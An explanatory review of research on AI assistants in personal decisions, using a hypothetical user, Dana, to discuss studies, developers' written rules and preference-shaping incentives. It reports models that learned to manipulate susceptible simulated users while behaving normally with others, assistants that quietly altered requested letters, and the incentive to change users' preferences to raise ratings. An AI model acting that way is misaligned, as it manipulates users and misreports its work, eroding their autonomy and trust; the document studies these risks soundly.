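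Participants also worried about their use of AI. One feared that she was considering only the options the AI listed. The student who sometimes let ChatGPT decide on courses and housing felt that "her boundaries were being invaded" and insisted that she alone was responsible for the outcome. The doctoral student thought people had to keep struggling with ethical questions to remain human, but admitted that he found this tiresome and left it to machines. The participants still planned to use AI as much as before or more.

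Diaries show a similar mix of gains and losses. Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 German university students keep notes on AI for ten days. The notes contained 173 statements about gains and 232 about losses. Saving time was the most common gain, at 22% of the gain statements. Another 6% concerned help with decisions and with structuring information, and 7% concerned being able to ask questions that students would not dare ask a person. Of the loss statements, 23% concerned skills such as critical thinking and tolerance of frustration, and 12% concerned control or autonomy.

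The diaries do not establish that AI took more from these students than it gave them. The students were in a university research seminar and had instructions to record losses as well as gains. The losses they recorded included general concerns such as unemployment and monopolies, and the autonomy category included control over personal data. Ten days is too short to observe a decline in critical thinking, so many of the entries about lost skills are probably predictions. Time savings are easier to observe as they happen, so the diaries could overstate both present benefits and future harms.

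In the largest of these self-report studies, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. Across the survey, workers' effort had also shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

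The survey cannot show that trust in AI causes people to think less, since workers may trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought. If the pattern does extend to personal decisions, it would be a problem for people who are unsure what they want, because they have little confidence to question a fluent answer. That would also be consistent with Chi and colleagues' finding that drafted goals reduced commitment more among people with low self-efficacy. But a worker can check a report against the facts and the client's instructions. Dana has nothing similar to check a recommendation against, so the kind of thinking that replaced production in these jobs may be harder to apply to her own life.

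### When records and self-reports disagree

Chat records are better evidence than users' own reports of how often people ask AI for verdicts, because people misremember this and tend to err in their own favour. A survey that asks people whether they let AI decide for them will probably underestimate how many do. When people agree that AI helps them think, their answers have the same weakness, since many people whose records were classified mistakenly believed they mostly asked for perspectives.

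Users know more about why they asked than the records show. A student who wants confirmation of a flat she has already chosen looks the same in the records as one who has no idea where to live. Cheng and colleagues mention research on coin flips in which people's reactions to the result reflected what they already wanted. Dana might likewise ask which job to take, feel disappointed by the answer and discover her preference. The classifier would count this as an oracle request, although it clarified what she wanted. But asking an assistant is a less reliable way to discover a preference than flipping a coin, because the assistant may talk her out of her disappointment with the reasons it gives, or may have guessed her preference and agreed with it.

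People can also be wrong about their purposes. The student who says she had already chosen the flat may have been less certain than she remembers, especially if choosing it made her like it more. Neither she nor her chat record can show what she would have done without the assistant.

Researchers could learn more by combining usage records with users' own reports. Cheng and colleagues propose asking people to label some of their own messages with what they intended and what resulted, and Anthropic considers follow-up interviews with people who have received guidance promising. It would be useful to contact people within a day of their asking an assistant for a decision, ask what they had favoured beforehand and how long they had thought about it, and ask months later whether they still stood by the choice. If people who had thought for weeks stood by their choices and people who asked at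 once did not, the timing of the request would matter more than its wording. To find out whether the assistant caused the difference, researchers would also have to ask a randomly chosen group to wait a few days before consulting it.

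## How assistants are designed to handle personal decisions

An assistant's developer writes rules for its behaviour and chooses what its training rewards, and both help determine how much of a user's decision the assistant takes over. The rules and rewards can conflict. For example, an assistant may be instructed to respect a user's judgment but still learn from training that people like being told what to do.

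### The developers' written rules

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company announced a new version in January 2026 and acknowledged that Claude's answers would not always follow it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user". They want Claude to treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them, and also to care about their deeper interests. These aims usually agree, but they could conflict if a user asked Claude to judge her career every night for a month.

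Under Claude's constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said she wants to improve her skills. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. When OpenAI released an earlier version in 2025, it said models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". Models were meant to work out people's goals, clarify their assumptions and criticise their plans where appropriate, without steering them towards an agenda. Later that year the company added a section discouraging language that could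 contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

Neither company forbids its assistant from telling Dana which job to take. Askell and Carlsmith mostly avoid strict rules of that kind because of how Claude might generalize from them. If they trained it to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, they think it might learn to protect itself at the user's expense in other situations too. A rule against ever giving a verdict on a personal question could have the same effect.

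### Endorsing one's own reliance

The reflection test is close to Frankfurt's idea of endorsing a desire, except that it depends on what a person would approve of if she thought about it. The test is easy to apply when Dana has the assistant compare the two pension schemes, because she would be glad of that however long she reflected. It is harder to apply to her nightly question about whether to move. On reflection, she might say that asking steadies her, or she might be dismayed by how often she asks.

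The assistant has to guess which, and it may have influenced the answer, as with Frankfurt's test. If it has told Dana for six weeks that sensible people get a second opinion on everything, she may sincerely approve of consulting it every night because of that advice.

A single answer given in the chat is therefore weak evidence. Dana could consider the question before she starts using the assistant, after two weeks without it, or with her chat history in front of her. Each option has a drawback; before she starts, for instance, she doesn't know what the help is like. But if she gave the same answer every time, it would be hard to attribute that answer to the assistant's influence.

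### An incentive to change the user

Reflection is slow and hard to measure, so a developer may prefer to ask users to rate a conversation when it ends. This creates a problem even if every rating is honest.

Suppose that before talking to an assistant, Dana would rate staying at her firm on better terms at 8 out of 10 and taking a new job at 5. The assistant could help her negotiate with her current employer, which would leave her preferences unchanged. Or it could spend the evening praising ambition, after which she rates the new job at 9 and staying on better terms at 4, and accepts the offer.

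| Approach | Outcome | Rating by her earlier preferences | Rating by her preferences after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her negotiate | She stays on better terms | 8 | 8 |
| Praise ambition | She takes the new job | 5 | 9 |

In symbols, let *a* be the approach, *o*(*a*) the outcome it leads to, and θ₁(*a*) Dana's preferences afterwards. A rating at the end measures

U(*o*(*a*); θ₁(*a*)).

An assistant can raise this number by improving the outcome or by changing the preferences Dana uses to judge it. Training on the final rating favours praising ambition, which is rated 9, over the alternative, which is rated 8.

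If the assistant judged the options by Dana's earlier preferences, θ₀, it would favour negotiation by 8 to 5 and have no incentive to change her preferences. But it would also penalise some changes she has good reason to welcome. For example, the assistant might have suggested a day with the new team, where Dana found that she loved the work. The numbers in the second row could be the same in that case. We can tell from them that her earlier and later preferences disagree, but not which are right.

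*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) represents what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Most earlier work held this function fixed, but the paper's model lets the AI system's actions change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the results as showing that each common training method implicitly favours the person's preferences at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, training on human feedback favours her later evaluations, and maximising engagement favours what she wants right now.

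Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious standard, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every version of the person's preferences. Suppose that without help Dana would stay on her old terms, which she would rate 7 before the chat and 3 after an evening of praise for ambition. Negotiating would pass, with ratings of 8 and 4, but the new job would fail because she would rate it only 5 before the chat. A drawback is that the job would also fail if she had come to want it by spending a day with the team instead of hearing praise. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this standard would often do nothing.

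An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a model has to discover the strategy during training. Much of the feedback that developers use concerns single replies, so an assistant would get no direct reward for reshaping someone over months, and the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not reward taking over. However, when Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and treat the others normally. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but a company that checked only average behaviour could miss the problem.

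### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think it is unrealistic to expect an assistant not to influence what people want. They propose that it should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. They suggest five, which might apply to Dana as follows:

- **Inner coherence.** The assistant should not set her immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another for long.
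- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she should not wish that things had gone another way.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some comparison, such as minimal help or a human adviser.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect her preferences, such as a wrong idea of teachers' hours, should not grow.
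- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open, perhaps by suggesting the six-month trial before a resignation.

The proposal is more realistic than a ban on influence, and the last two limits would be useful even to a developer who rejected the rest. But the second is circular in the same way as the reflection test. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end, which the assistant has helped to form. In the example, the version of Dana who heard ambition praised for an evening endorses her new job at 9 out of 10.

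Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases, but it limits how far preferences move regardless of the cause. A day with the new team could count as much toward the limit as an evening of flattery. The formulas have further problems. Kanwal and Tran define Δ(*t*) as the distance at time *t* between Dana's expected preferences with the assistant and under the comparison. They cap the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period, and to limit the speed of change they also cap each Δ(*t*). But the cap on each Δ(*t*) limits the distance at any moment, so it would permit a sudden jump within the limit and forbid a slow drift beyond it. The cap on the sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If something Dana learned in the first week permanently moved her preferences by one point, that change would add 52 points to the sum over a year of weekly steps, while a whim of the same size lasting one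 step would add one.

Coherence is also a doubtful goal for an assistant to pursue. Dana's career and her relationship really do conflict, and an assistant could reduce the conflict by talking her out of caring about one of them. Christman's brainwashed person, whose wants fit together perfectly, is an extreme example of coherence produced by outside influence.

Kanwal and Tran concede much of this. They call their formalism a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They also accept that what would happen without intervention is an unsuitable baseline for someone whose current path involves addiction or discrimination. They have not tested the proposal on people. Someone would also have to decide how much Dana may change, and she might reasonably want to make that decision herself.

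### Questions that make people less careful

A simpler approach, which many assistants now use, is to ask clarifying questions when a request is vague. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's scrutiny of the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences first, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. For each person, two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement. In one, a buyer needed a lock installed within a week, and the assistant proposed one that would take two weeks to arrive.

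People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%.

The questions do not seem to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. People who were asked them also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% against 61%, so the gap between acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations fitted their stated preferences, while the other group got options picked at random.

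People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. They apparently assumed that the assistant had dealt with that part properly because they had told it what they wanted.

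Clarifying questions like these collect information so that the assistant can choose, while questions about what an ordinary Tuesday would be like are meant to help Dana choose. The two kinds of question may feel much the same to her. If an assistant interviews her sensitively for twenty minutes and then recommends the job, she may check its reasons less than if it had recommended the job at once.

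### Comments on the user's own reasoning

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that leave the reasoning to the user throughout. ProberBot, a chatbot from University College London, questioned people about their investment decisions. Some of the same researchers later built ExtendAI, which asks users to write out their reasoning first and then adds comments. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Leon Reicherts and colleagues had people make investment decisions with ExtendAI and with an assistant that simply recommended trades. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while the other assistant gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use.

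Dana would plausibly face the same trade-off. Comments on her notes could show her that she has assumed Luis cannot work remotely, but they are less likely to mention teaching if nothing in the notes suggests it. The study was small and about money, where people at least agree that more is better, so it provides little evidence about whether her goal would suit her.

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to elicit people's values directly. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. To find the value behind each opinion, it asked what they would pay attention to in each case, and summarised that value on a card for them to approve. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given context. About 89% felt the process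 represented them well.

The interviews were meant to guide the behaviour of AI models, so the study did not follow what people did in their own lives. It is also unclear how much people's approval of a card proves, because the chatbot wrote the summaries. People who accept a draft of their own values may be recognising what they meant, or they may be adopting something close to it, as in the choice blindness experiments. A better test would have been to include some subtly wrong cards and count how many people objected.

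### Training assistants to give fewer verdicts

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues tried to change the answers that assistants give. They classed a reply as oracular if it gave the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, "yes, you should" is oracular, but facts about PhD programmes or help with thinking it over are not.

The researchers first tried adding an instruction that described what the user wanted. Telling the model that the user wanted to work the matter out herself reduced oracular replies in all seven models tested, and telling it that she wanted a fast answer increased them. Asking the model to consider her long-term goals was not enough. When the models had to infer the user's goal, the three commercial ones inferred that she wanted a fast answer between 47% and 58% of the time. The four open models, whose weights anyone can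 download, did so at most 8% of the time.

The second remedy was retraining. The researchers took several thousand prompts that had received oracular replies, generated a less oracular alternative to each reply, and trained the open models to prefer the alternatives. This worked about as well as the added instruction.

In a comparison with 198 participants, those asked simply which reply they preferred chose the retrained model's 46% of the time, reliably less than half. Those asked which reply would better help them "develop their own interpretation" chose the retrained model's 53% of the time, a result that could be due to chance. An automatic quality score of the kind developers use in training rated the least oracular models lowest, so a company relying on such scores would tend to undo the change. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone went on to think more independently.

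### Holding users to what they said before

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, so Dana doesn't have to explain about Luis each time, but what the assistant remembers about her may be out of date. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied what happens when a user changes her mind.

In an experiment by Yang, six models each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. The executive then reversed his decision and asked for a letter carrying out the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 trials and usually asked him to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. The earlier conversation explains why some models held back, because the five that Yang retested without it wrote every letter. Of the 197 letters delivered after the full conversation, 71 contained changes nobody had requested,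 such as an added apology.

The executive never explained his reversal, and a good human assistant might have queried it too. Quietly changing the letter is harder to defend. Yang tested its effects on 360 people who managed an imaginary investment. With an assistant, they wrote a letter supporting a start-up. After bad news, they chose to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. The replies were scripted and differed between groups:

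| Assistant's response | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% |
| Questioned or resisted the decision first (three versions) | 47% to 60% | 47% to 60% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 61% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 87% | 12% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that kept the investment pending. Eleven said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred suspension, but they may have formed that preference only after sending the letter. People in this group reported no more questioning of their decision by the assistant than people whose assistant had obeyed.

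The scenario probably exaggerates the danger. No real money was at stake, participants could not edit the letter themselves, and many were not firmly committed to their decision. Even in the group whose assistant followed instructions, 43% came to prefer suspension. Dana would be more likely to notice if her resignation letter asked for a leave of absence, but she might miss a smaller change, such as a line telling Luis that she is "still open to staying".

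Personalisation can also make an assistant give way too easily, though one study found the opposite for personal advice. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models' replies with and without a description of an invented user. On requests for personal advice, an AI judge usually found the personalised reply more comforting, but found it more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Knowing about Dana might therefore help an assistant tell her that the salary is not her real worry.

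In a longer test with one model, a simulated user spent ten rounds arguing for an immediate preference over a long-term goal. A description of the user made no difference by itself, but the model sided with the immediate preference more often when the user argued from personal experience. If Dana wanted to give up her teacher training after a bad week, a vivid account of that week might be enough to persuade the assistant to agree.

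An assistant can give too much weight to what Dana wanted in March or to what she wants tonight, and she would not always endorse her latest instruction. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant never to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, it refused, and he was delighted. He had set the rule himself, whereas the executive had never asked to be held to his earlier opinion. Under Yang's recommendations, an assistant should normally follow the current instruction, may check whether a change is intended, and should point out any departure from the request outside the letter.

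### The case for giving an answer

All these designs require more effort from Dana, and she may reasonably not want that. She may already have thought it through and want one more opinion before Friday. If she asked a well-informed friend which job he would take and he only asked about her values, she would find him evasive. Askell and Carlsmith also have in mind a friend who speaks frankly, and they reject help that hedges everything.

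Withholding an answer from Dana for her own good is also paternalistic. Mill thought that people develop by choosing, but he opposed forcing them to do things for their own good. An assistant that declines to give a verdict doesn't force anyone to do anything, since Dana can ask someone else. But not everyone can, and withholding answers would mainly hurt people who have no knowledgeable friend and can't afford a professional. On Christman's account, a person who knowingly hands over a decision can be exercising her autonomy.

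Users are divided over how an AI should answer personal questions. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had seen charts of their own chat records, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. All 52 had just learned how often they asked for verdicts, which may have made verdicts less appealing.

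Withholding a recommendation does not remove the assistant's influence either, as Rahman and colleagues' experiment showed, and it can make that influence harder to resist. If the assistant's questions lean towards the new job, Dana has no definite claim to argue with, as she would if it recommended the job and gave reasons.

The objection that an assistant is paternalistic when it questions people about their decisions is weaker if they have asked it to. A running coach is not being paternalistic when he makes a client run, because she hired him to do that. A user could likewise tell an assistant in advance to question her about big decisions and answer her directly about small ones. Most people will never change such a setting, however, so developers still have to choose a default.

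One possible default is to let users weigh their own priorities. The assistant could ask which way Dana leans, then say that it would take the job if her career came first and stay if evenings with Luis mattered more, and list the facts it could not check. This would take her very little time, but even a brief question beforehand has risks. In Yang's experiment, fewer people carried out their decision when the assistant first asked whether they wanted its view. Zheng and colleagues' participants read an answer less carefully once they had told the assistant what they wanted.
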